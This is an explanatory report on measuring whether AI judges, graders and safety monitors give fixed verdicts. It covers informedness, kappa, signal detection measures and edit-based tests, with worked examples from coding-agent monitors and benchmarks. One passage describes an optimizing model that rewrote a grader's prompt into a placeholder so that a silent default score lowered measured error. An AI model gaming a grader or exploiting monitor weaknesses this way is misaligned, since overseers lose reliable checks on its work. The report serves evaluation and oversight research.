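# Detecting fixed verdicts in AI judges, monitors and graders

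## What is a fixed verdict?

A fixed verdict is a verdict from an AI judge that stays the same, or nearly the same, across inputs that deserve different verdicts. An AI judge is a language model that evaluates content and returns a verdict. For example, it might mark another model's exam answers or decide whether an AI agent may run a command. Developers use AI judges because human review is slow and costly. A judge with a fixed verdict can still give a fluent reason for every decision, and it can do well on an accuracy test if most of the test items deserve the verdict it always returns.

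In this report, a *judge* is a model together with its prompt, settings and parser (the code that turns the model's text into a grade), because any of these can cause a fixed verdict. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. A *grader* is a judge that marks answers as right or wrong, scores them or picks the better of two. A *monitor* is a judge that reads an AI system's outputs or planned actions and passes or flags them.

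### What goes in and what comes out

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the item or items to evaluate, and C is the context, which consists of the task instructions, the criteria and sometimes a few worked examples. P is the model, and R is the result, which may be a label, a score, a ranking or a preference. With one item the judge gives an absolute verdict, with two it compares them, and with more it ranks them. Comparing two answers is the best-studied method. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that it has limited use where no second answer exists or where a finer scale matters.

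One example of an AI grader is the standard one in Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the prompt contains a question, the answer being tested and a criterion, such as that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. The grader reasons in writing and ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A parser then looks for the last such line, to avoid using a grade planted in the answer, and the software averages the results into an accuracy figure.

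Judges do this work in three main places. In benchmarks, they supply the score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) relies on a panel of models to decide whether a chatbot's response to an adversarial prompt was hazardous. In training, they supply the reward, which is the number that the training process tries to raise. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a set-up in which a judge checks each response against a list of criteria, and the weighted verdicts add up to the reward. They also vet agents' actions. According to Anthropic, a classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code, checks each action against a set of decision criteria before the action runs, in place of a person clicking "approve".

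### The forms it takes

In its simplest form, a fixed verdict means the judge returns the same output whatever it reads. A strong leaning with rare exceptions is harder to notice. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the good feedback, but that rate is misleading because they typically approved more than 75% of the bad feedback too.

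Other judges distinguish good from bad well in one condition but not in another. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, built pairs of action plans for a retail agent, identical except that one plan contained a single wrong change to the shop's records. When Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the action that differed, it rejected 98.5% of the bad versions and 3.2% of the good ones. When the same action came at the end of a batch of eight, it rejected every plan, good and bad, a failure that tests on single actions alone would not have revealed.

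A judge that compares two answers can have a fixed verdict tied to position, such as always picking the first answer, whatever it says. If the experimenter shuffles the order, each of the two competing systems wins about half the time, so the judge's record looks balanced. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures this bias with the *position flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the judge chooses a different answer when the two answers swap places. A judge that always picks the first answer has a flip rate of 100%. Repeating the question in the same order does not reveal this bias, and the paper found models that agreed with themselves almost perfectly across repeated runs (a reliability coefficient above 0.95) while showing severe position bias.

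Sometimes the software supplies a default verdict because it cannot read the model's reply. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a grader that rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model that repeatedly rewrote the grader's prompt to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. Without the guide, the grader returned prose with no ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 for every quality. The system adopted this prompt because the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A constant 3 was closer to the average reference score than the original grader's mix of 4s and 5s.

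A default can also replace a verdict the model did reach. *DUET* (2026) reports a case where a grader called a run excellent but its score never registered, so the software logged a mid-range value.

In safety software, the default verdict tends to be a flag. One parser in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library returns "harmful" whenever it fails to read the reply, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*. According to NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, a guard model that reasons before it answers can also use up its output limit (1,024 tokens, or word fragments, by default) and return nothing, which the parser typically reads as unsafe. Blocking what one cannot read may be a sensible precaution, but in a log it looks the same as a judgement about the content unless someone records the difference.

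Some developers do record when a judge fails to return a usable verdict. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect marks an unreadable grader reply as "unscored" and leaves it out of the accuracy figure. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials for the reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. But leaving replies out makes the test easier if a judge fails mostly on hard items, and about 9.7% of the verdicts that Jain and colleagues collected had no usable label. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that if each judge is scored only on the items it agreed to judge, different judges are scored on different items. Counting a refusal as another kind of verdict would be worse, because a judge that refused everything would then get a perfect score for consistency.

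Researchers use several names for these leanings. Jain and colleagues use "agreeableness", Han and colleagues use "rejectivity", and psychologists have long used "response bias" for a person's tendency to give one answer regardless of the stimulus. "Leniency" is also common, but its meaning varies. Wahi applies it to graders that reward tidy-looking code and overlook what the code will do when it runs. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) uses it for the difference between a judge's acceptance rate and that of a human consensus. A judge could still match the human rate exactly while approving items at random.

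### The two-by-two table

A lopsided record does not prove that a verdict is fixed. OpenAI reports that its reviewer approves around 99% of the agent actions that reach it. Suppose it sees 1,000 actions and flags 10. The reviewer is perfect if those 10 were the only dangerous ones, but useless if it flagged them at random. The approval rate is the same either way, so evaluating the reviewer requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

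With that knowledge, every verdict falls into one of four cells. Take 1,000 answers of which 75 are bad, close to the share of bad feedback in the data of Jain and colleagues, and a grader that approves everything:

| | Grader passes | Grader flags |
|---|---|---|
| **75 bad answers** | 75 (missed) | 0 (caught) |
| **925 good answers** | 925 (rightly passed) | 0 (false alarms) |

The grader is right 925 times out of 1,000, an accuracy of 92.5%, but it catches none of the 75 bad items. The *base rate* is the share of judged items that are bad, here 7.5%. The *catch rate* is the share of bad items that the judge flags, here 0 out of 75. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good items that it flags, here 0 out of 925. *Informedness*, written J, is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0 − 0 = 0.

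A monitor that flags everything catches all 75 bad items, a catch rate of 100%, and raises 925 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 100%. Its accuracy is only 7.5%, but J is again zero because the monitor, like the grader that approves everything, doesn't distinguish good items from bad ones.

J is zero for any judge whose verdict is unrelated to whether the item is good or bad. Such a judge flags the same share q of the bad items and of the good ones, so J = q − q = 0. A judge that separates the two perfectly gets J = 1, and one that flags good items more often than bad ones gets a negative J. The measure comes from a 1950 paper by the statistician W. J. Youden. It also works for comparisons between two answers if the pairs in which the first answer is worse count as the "bad" items. A judge that always picks the first answer then flags no pairs, good or bad, and gets zero.

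Accuracy mixes these rates with the base rate. Writing π for the base rate,

accuracy = π × catch rate + (1 − π) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A grader that approves everything therefore has an accuracy of 1 − π, a figure that depends on the test set and owes nothing to the grader. In the data of Jain and colleagues, it would be 86.5% accurate on feedback that GPT-4 wrote and 95.4% accurate on feedback from Claude 3 Opus, only because Claude 3 Opus made fewer mistakes. J would be zero on both. (Cohen's kappa and signal detection theory offer other ways to discount the base rate or the leaning.)

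The next table adds two judges of the same 1,000 answers. One flags 7.5% of the answers at random. The other has the error rates that Jain and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in their panel that caught the largest share of bad feedback.

| Judge | Caught, of 75 | False alarms, of 925 | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 92.5% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 75 | 925 | 7.5% | 0 |
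| Flags 7.5% at random | about 6 | about 69 | 86.1% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates | about 40 | about 150 | 81.5% | 0.37 |

The only judge in the table that responds to the content has a lower accuracy than the one that approves everything. It catches 40 bad answers but raises 150 false alarms, so it is more useful than blanket approval only where missing a bad answer does at least about four times as much harm as a false alarm. J weighs the two rates equally, regardless of the harm each error does. Where equal weighting is wrong, Han and colleagues multiply the false-alarm rate by a weight before subtracting it. The weight grows as bad items become rarer or false alarms more harmful. J is still the better test of whether a verdict is fixed, but a judge that passes it may not be worth deploying.

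Both rates have to come from the same judge under the same conditions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine permission requests of a coding session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fits a nearly fixed verdict of approval, since users of the product approve 97% of such requests, and the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The monitor's 89% is harder to interpret by itself, because a monitor that blocked 89% of all commands would have the same rate. That explanation is implausible here, because in ordinary use at the payroll company Gusto, only about 10% of sessions contained any blocks.

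Published error rates also need care because papers differ in which class they call "positive". Jain and colleagues call good feedback positive, so their "true negative rate" is a catch rate, and their "true positive rate" is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro they give a true positive rate of 83.8% and a true negative rate of 53.5%, which convert to a false-alarm rate of 16.2% and a catch rate of 53.5%. A paper on safety monitors would usually call the dangerous items positive, so its true positive rate would be the catch rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* avoids the word "positive" and gives a "false non-violating rate" of 16.4% and a "false violating rate" of 37.9%, which convert to a catch rate of 83.6%, a false-alarm rate of 37.9% and a J of about 0.46. Conventions can also vary within one software library. In NVIDIA's, a "yes" from the model means unsafe in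 the content check and safe in the fact check, so the code has to invert one of them. Below, all such results appear as catch rates and false-alarm rates, with the bad items as the ones to catch.

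## Why can a high accuracy or agreement score hide a fixed verdict?

A fixed verdict can earn high accuracy, as it did for the grader that approved everything. Other common scores can mislead too, though not all in the same way. The table shows each score for a *constant judge* that passes every item, when a share π of the items is bad.

| Score | What it measures | Constant judge's score |
|---|---|---|
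| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that are right | 1 − π |
| Agreement with humans | Share of verdicts that match a human label | Share of items that humans pass |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0 |
| Test-retest reliability | Agreement of the judge with itself on a repeat | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the catch rate and the share of good items passed | 50% |
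| AUC | How well the judge's graded scores rank bad items above good ones | 0.5 if the scores are constant too; otherwise it can be high |

Choosing a judge by accuracy can also lead to the wrong choice when neither candidate gives a fixed verdict. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violate a policy. The first judge catches 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and the second catches 57% with a false-alarm rate of 8%. The second has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because violations are rare and it flags fewer responses. But its J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, is lower (0.49 against 0.61).

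F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, is also higher for the second judge. It leaves out one of the four cells of the two-by-two table, so it changes with the choice of "positive" class. For the grader that approved all 1,000 answers, F1 is 0 if bad answers are the positive class and 0.96 if good ones are.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge to compare how often different models misbehave. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges exactly as J does. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's error rates at random from the full range from 0 to 1, so the margins could differ for real judges.

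### Agreement and kappa

Where no answer key exists, evaluators usually measure how often a judge agrees with people. If people pass 90% of the items, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement to expect if the judge returned the same verdicts in the same proportions but assigned them to items at random:

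κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Shuffling a constant judge's verdicts changes nothing, so its chance agreement equals its observed agreement of 90%, and its kappa is 0.

Like accuracy, kappa depends on the base rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rates in the earlier table give a kappa of 0.37, the same as J, if half of the items are bad, but only 0.22 if 7.5% are bad.

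The test, rather than the judge, can also cause a kappa of 0. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better, and its standard loading code always puts the better answer first. According to *Reliability without Validity*, every judge then gets a kappa of 0, because no set of verdicts can beat chance agreement when the correct label is always the same. Randomising the order gave kappas between 0.62 and 0.90 on the same benchmark.

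### Does chance explain the gap?

*Reliability without Validity* compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 models from nine providers. The tests ran in March and April 2026 and produced about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labelled by human experts who could also call a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct labels, and RewardBench contributed 2,981 pairs.

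On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 percentage points, compared with about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement. It describes MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (first answer better, second better, tie) and concludes that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

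The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. With three balanced labels, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. With two balanced labels, chance agreement is one half, and the same 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would need a chance agreement of 71%, which would arise, for example, if the labels were so unbalanced that judges and experts both chose the same one of two labels 82% of the time.

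Ties probably explain most of the difference. The paper's agreement figure leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, but its kappa appears to include them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement both ways. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded and on 66% when they were included. With chance levels of one half and one third, those figures give kappas of 0.70 and 0.49. The second is almost exactly the kappa that the best judges of 2026 got.

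The size of the effect is plausible too. Suppose a judge never calls a tie and agrees with the experts on 85% of the pairs they don't call ties. If the experts call 19% of all pairs ties, the judge gets all of those wrong, and its kappa falls from 0.70 without the ties to 0.48 with them.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this reading. Its kappa is close to what two balanced labels predict on the two benchmarks that ask only for a choice between two answers, and far below it on MT-Bench:

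| Benchmark | Agreement | Kappa predicted from two balanced labels | Kappa reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 84.8% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| JudgeBench | 95.6% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 94.3% | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The paper is right to recommend reporting kappa beside raw agreement, but its MT-Bench figures are not evidence that the judges' verdicts are nearly fixed. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with the experts on only about half of the non-tied pairs.

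Dropping ties can hide a fixed verdict in another way. Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Their figures without ties therefore exclude every pair on which the judge's choice changed with the order. If a judge always chose the first answer, every pair would be excluded. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time with ties counted, and an early Claude model 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 84%, so most of the difference between the models disappeared. Claude's 84% is based on 1,475 of its 3,062 votes.

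Even a properly calculated kappa may not carry over to another benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.47, but 20th on JudgeBench, with 0.28. The judges' kappas were all within 0.14 of each other on MT-Bench, so a small difference there can change the ranking a lot, but they spanned a range of 0.60 on JudgeBench.

### Repeatability

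Test-retest reliability is easy to measure because it needs no correct labels, but a judge that always gives the same verdict will agree with itself perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is undefined for a judge that never varies. But if the judge gives a different verdict on just one item, and repeats it on every run, its alpha is the maximum of 1.

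The experimenters ran each item three to five times with response caching off. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a coefficient of 0.992, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.988. These are the position-biased models mentioned earlier, whose choices were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. Qwen's kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29, the third lowest. MiniMax M2.7, the least repeatable judge on MT-Bench (0.888), had the fifth-highest kappa on JudgeBench, 0.72. High repeatability is therefore poor evidence that a judge responds to content, though low repeatability is still a fault worth fixing.

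Other reliability coefficients that need no labels have a similar problem. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten claims. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that rises when marks on different checklist items rise and fall together. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the true marks, so a flawless grader would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Comparing the judge's marks with the true marks was more informative, because it showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present.

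### A misplaced threshold or poor discrimination?

A J near zero shows that a verdict is nearly fixed, but not why. The judge may have no useful information about which items are bad, or it may have that information but apply a threshold so high or so low that the verdict rarely changes. Changing the threshold would help only in the second case.

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the two. It assumes that every item gives the judge some evidence that the item is bad, and that the judge flags the item when the evidence exceeds the threshold. The amount of evidence varies between items but is higher on average for bad ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. They differed partly because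 they used different thresholds.

The theory has two main measures:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for bad items and the average for good items. When d′ = 0, the judge cannot tell bad items from good ones. The *criterion*, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The judge leans towards passing items when c is positive and towards flagging them when c is negative.

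Jain and colleagues found that a typical model had a catch rate of about 25% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. For a grader with those rates, z(25%) = −0.67 and z(4%) = −1.75, so d′ = 1.08 and c = 1.21. The grader can discriminate to some extent but leans strongly towards approval. If its threshold moved to the midpoint (c = 0), the catch rate would be about 70% and the false-alarm rate about 30%, raising J from 0.21 to 0.41.

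The midpoint gives the highest J, but it isn't always the best setting. In a batch of 75 bad and 925 good answers, moving to the midpoint would catch about 34 more bad answers and add about 236 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a missed bad answer does at least seven times as much harm as a false alarm.

A monitor that flags 97% of bad items and 93.5% of good ones has a d′ of 0.37 and a c of −1.70. Its bias is even stronger, and is towards flagging, but moving the threshold to the midpoint would raise J only from 0.035 to 0.15. According to the model, no threshold would help much, because the monitor is poor at distinguishing bad items from good ones.

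Both diagnoses assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for good and bad items. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, yes-or-no verdicts at one threshold are not enough to test this assumption, and if it is false, d′ changes with the threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small language models that answered factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The spread was unequal in all 42 conditions, and the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger was mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. Because the models weren't judging other models' work, the result is no firm guide to whether good or bad items would have the wider spread for a judge.

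The assumption matters a great deal here. If s is the spread for good items divided by the spread for bad items, changing the threshold moves the judge along the line z(catch rate) = a + s × z(false-alarm rate). One measured pair of rates fixes a for any assumed s, and the best J on that line follows:

| Assumed spread | Grader's best J | Monitor's best J |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (s = 1) | 0.41 | 0.15 |
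| Wider for bad items (s = 0.6) | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Wider for good items (s = 1.67) | 0.62 | 0.04 |

If bad items have a wider spread, the diagnoses reverse, and a new threshold would help the grader little and the monitor a lot. One pair of rates is therefore only a first indication of which fault a judge has, especially when both rates are close to 0 or 100%.

### What graded scores add

When a judge returns a score, the evaluator can try different thresholds on the same verdicts. A rating from 1 to 5, for example, allows four thresholds. Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. J is the height of a point on this curve above the diagonal that represents chance.

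The area under the curve, or *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half. It doesn't assume normal curves or equal spread. But AUC covers every threshold, so it doesn't depend on the one in use. A monitor with an AUC of 0.9 would still pass everything if its threshold were above all its scores. Evaluators therefore need AUC to measure discrimination, and the catch and false-alarm rates to check the judge's verdicts.

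Confidence scores are useful only if they vary with the content being judged. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. A rule that overrode its less confident rejections would have had almost no difference in confidence to use. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was more useful, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances.

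### Rates of exactly 0 or 100%

The formula for d′ fails for a judge that always gives the same verdict, because its hit rate and false-alarm rate are either both 0% or both 100%. The z-scores of the two rates are then both minus infinity or both plus infinity, and the difference between them is undefined. A common remedy, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the count in each cell of the two-by-two table.

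*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) showed by simulation that such corrections distort the result most when the threshold is extreme. Another common rule replaces only rates of exactly 0 or 100%. Under that rule, for an observer with a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the average estimate was only 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. A small test could therefore make a monitor that flags too readily look worse at discriminating than it is.

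The log-linear rule can also make a judge that ignores the content appear to discriminate. For the grader that approves all 75 bad and all 925 good answers, it changes the catch rate from 0 to 0.5/76 and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 0.5/926, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. This error arises because the two classes differ in size. J needs no correction and is correctly zero.

A correction also affects the main result of Chen and colleagues. Each recommendation in their test either met all of the user's criteria or broke one, and the evidence that revealed the fault was always visible. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. When the evidence was not labelled by restaurant, adding this account left the catch rate at about 99% to 100% but raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and J fell from about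 0.60 to 0.40.

The paper concludes that the judges discriminated as well as before and only their threshold moved, because d′ was 2.42 without the detailed account and 2.66 with it, while c went from −0.94 to −1.59. But the judges caught all 285 faulty recommendations that came with the account, so the second d′ depends on the correction for a perfect hit rate. With the same perfect record on ten times as many items, d′ would have been about 3.3. The results fit a threshold shift, since judges that had lost the ability to discriminate would probably have missed some faults, but they are much weaker evidence that sensitivity stayed the same.

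### Can the threshold move by itself?

Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty changes. Remedies that work for a changed threshold would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

There is some evidence that the threshold can move separately in language models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar yes-or-no task, in which models decide whether an action is warranted. Two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy on one benchmark, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called a tool even when it should have, and Phi called one on most examples, including many that didn't need it. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which way a model leans, but the two separate rates or c would.

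The researchers then changed the leaning by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. With this change, Mistral 24B called a tool on 55% of examples instead of 37%, and c moved from 0.39 to −0.13, though accuracy fell by about 3 points. They also trained four models, each to imitate its own altered version, which moved the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity.

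Other adjustments change both a judge's leaning and its discrimination. Cacioli expected *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, to act as a threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c but also raised AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models' answers became less accurate. A developer who adjusts a judge to correct its leaning therefore has to measure its discrimination again.

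## Does the verdict change when the content changes?

Catch rates and false-alarm rates measure how well a judge separates good items from bad ones, but not what it bases its verdicts on. If the bad answers in a test set happen to be shorter, a judge that responds only to length will get a fairly high J. A more direct test is to change one item in a controlled way and see whether the verdict changes.

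The test needs two kinds of edit. A *neutral edit* changes the wording or layout but not the correct verdict, such as reordering two clauses. A *content edit* is the smallest change that makes a different verdict correct. For example, if the evidence covers only some patients, the edit could replace "some patients" with "all patients". Each version goes to the judge in a separate call, because including both in one call could reveal the edit and suggest that it matters. *Invariance*, S, is the share of neutral edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged, and *content sensitivity*, R, is the share of content edits that change it. A good judge scores close to 1 on both.

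### Where the test comes from

*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from software engineering. Programmers who don't know a program's correct output can often still say how the output should respond to a change in the input. The researchers used this to test programs that rate the sentiment of tweets. Their invariance tests made changes that shouldn't affect the rating, such as swapping one place name for another. That swap changed the rating from Google's commercial service in 20.8% of cases. Their directional tests made changes that should move the rating in a known direction. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made Google's rating more positive in 34.6% of cases.

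These directional tests required only that the rating not move in the wrong direction, so a program that gave every tweet the same rating would have passed. R is stricter because it requires the rating to change.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test items in ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals. Under the paper's measure, *contrast consistency*, a model gets credit only if it gets every version of an item right. Given a good and a bad version, a judge would have to pass the good one and flag the bad one, so a judge that always gives the same verdict would get no credit.

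### What S and R can tell apart

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defined S and R for AI judges. (The restaurant test came from a different team.) The paper classifies an edit by its effect on the correct verdict under a given criterion, however much text the edit changes. For example, rewriting a paragraph in a more formal style is neutral if the judge is checking a claim against evidence, but it is a content edit if the judge is grading tone.

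A constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A test needs both neutral and content edits, because the constant judge would get a perfect score on neutral edits alone, and the judge that always changes its verdict would get one on content edits alone.

Other judges ignore the item without always returning the same verdict. Suppose a judge approves with probability p on every call, whatever it reads. Its verdicts on the two versions match if it approves both, with probability p², or rejects both, with probability (1 − p)². The kind of edit makes no difference, so

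S = p² + (1 − p)²

R = 2p(1 − p)

S + R = [p + (1 − p)]² = 1.

A judge that approves 90% of items at random has S = 0.82 and R = 0.18. You can't tell from either figure alone that it ignores the content. It is more useful to measure how far R exceeds 1 − S, the rate at which the verdict changes after neutral edits. The difference is S + R − 1, which has the same form as J, with content edits as the items to catch and a changed verdict as the flag.

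Chen and colleagues prove that the average of S and R is the same for the constant judge and the flipper, so a low pass mark admits both. This does not establish their broader claim that no single number computed from S and R can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. The average is 0.5 for every judge on the line S + R = 1, including these two, so any pass mark above 0.5 excludes them all. The choice of formula does matter, because the harmonic mean of S and R is 0.50 for a coin-tossing judge but only 0.48 for the average values that Chen and colleagues measured in real judges.

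Combining S and R into a single number loses information. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.30 misses most changes, and one with S = 0.60 and R = 0.65 is unstable, but S + R − 1 is 0.25 for both.

R also ignores the direction of the change. A judge that passes every bad version and flags every good one has S = 1 and R = 1, like a perfect judge. Computing J on the same pairs solves this, because J equals the share of pairs on which the verdict changed the right way minus the share on which it changed the wrong way. But if the edited version is always the bad one, a judge can get a J of 1 just by flagging any text that shows signs of editing.

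| Judge | S | R | S + R − 1 | J on content edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 90% at random | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags every edited text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flags the good, passes the bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the content edits always turn a good item into a bad one, a judge can be scored by how much more often it flags the edited versions than the originals, minus the same difference for neutral edits. This score is correct for all six rows, at 1 for the perfect judge, −1 for the reversed one and 0 for the other four. It doesn't measure instability, so S is still worth reporting.

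S and R depend on the threshold, as J does, so comparing judges by R at their default settings can favour the worse one. A judge that changes its verdict after 60% of content edits and 55% of neutral ones barely distinguishes between them, but looks sensitive if only R is considered. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking each judge for a graded score, applying the threshold themselves and comparing R only at thresholds where S is at least 0.90.

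A judge can give different answers to the same input, so some of the changes after neutral edits may come from randomness. *JudgeSense* uses each judge's agreement with itself on an exact repeat as the baseline. Rewording the request lowered agreement below that baseline on all four tasks tested, by 0.181 on the task with a rating scale and by at most 0.057 on the others.

### Seven judges and overstated claims

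Chen and colleagues used scientific sentences that claimed no more than their evidence supported. The content edits made these sentences overclaim in one of two ways. A *scope* edit extends the claim to more cases, for example from one river basin to all basins. A *strength* edit keeps the same cases but states the claim with more certainty, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves". The neutral edits changed formatting, style, clause order or length.

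One model wrote the edits, a model from a second family checked them, and the judges came from other families. Three people then read all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and decided whether one sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. They agreed on 85% of pairwise comparisons. Their decisions determined which edits counted, leaving 246 content edits and 96 neutral edits.

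The human labels mattered because the model that checked the edits detected that the claim had grown in only 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits. In an earlier version of the pipeline, an edit counted only if this model passed it, and in one check it rejected all 12 strength edits. Such a filter keeps only the changes that a model can already detect, so any judge tested on them will look more sensitive than it is.

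| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits | S + R − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 0.376 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.151 |
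| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | 0.264 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of neutral edits and changed it after only 31.9% of content edits. Llama 4 Scout came close to a fixed verdict. All seven responded to content to some degree, since S + R is above 1 in every row. A badly placed default threshold can't explain the low R, because the researchers used the threshold that gave each judge its highest R with S at 0.90 or above. But some judges had few usable thresholds. GLM 4.7 Flash gave most score values so rarely that it had only two.

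The judges are only roughly matched on S because 0.90 is a minimum. Nemotron has a higher R than Gemini, but it also changed its verdict more often after neutral edits, and Gemini scores slightly higher on S + R − 1. The lowest and highest values of S, 0.906 and 0.979, differ by only seven of the 96 neutral edits.

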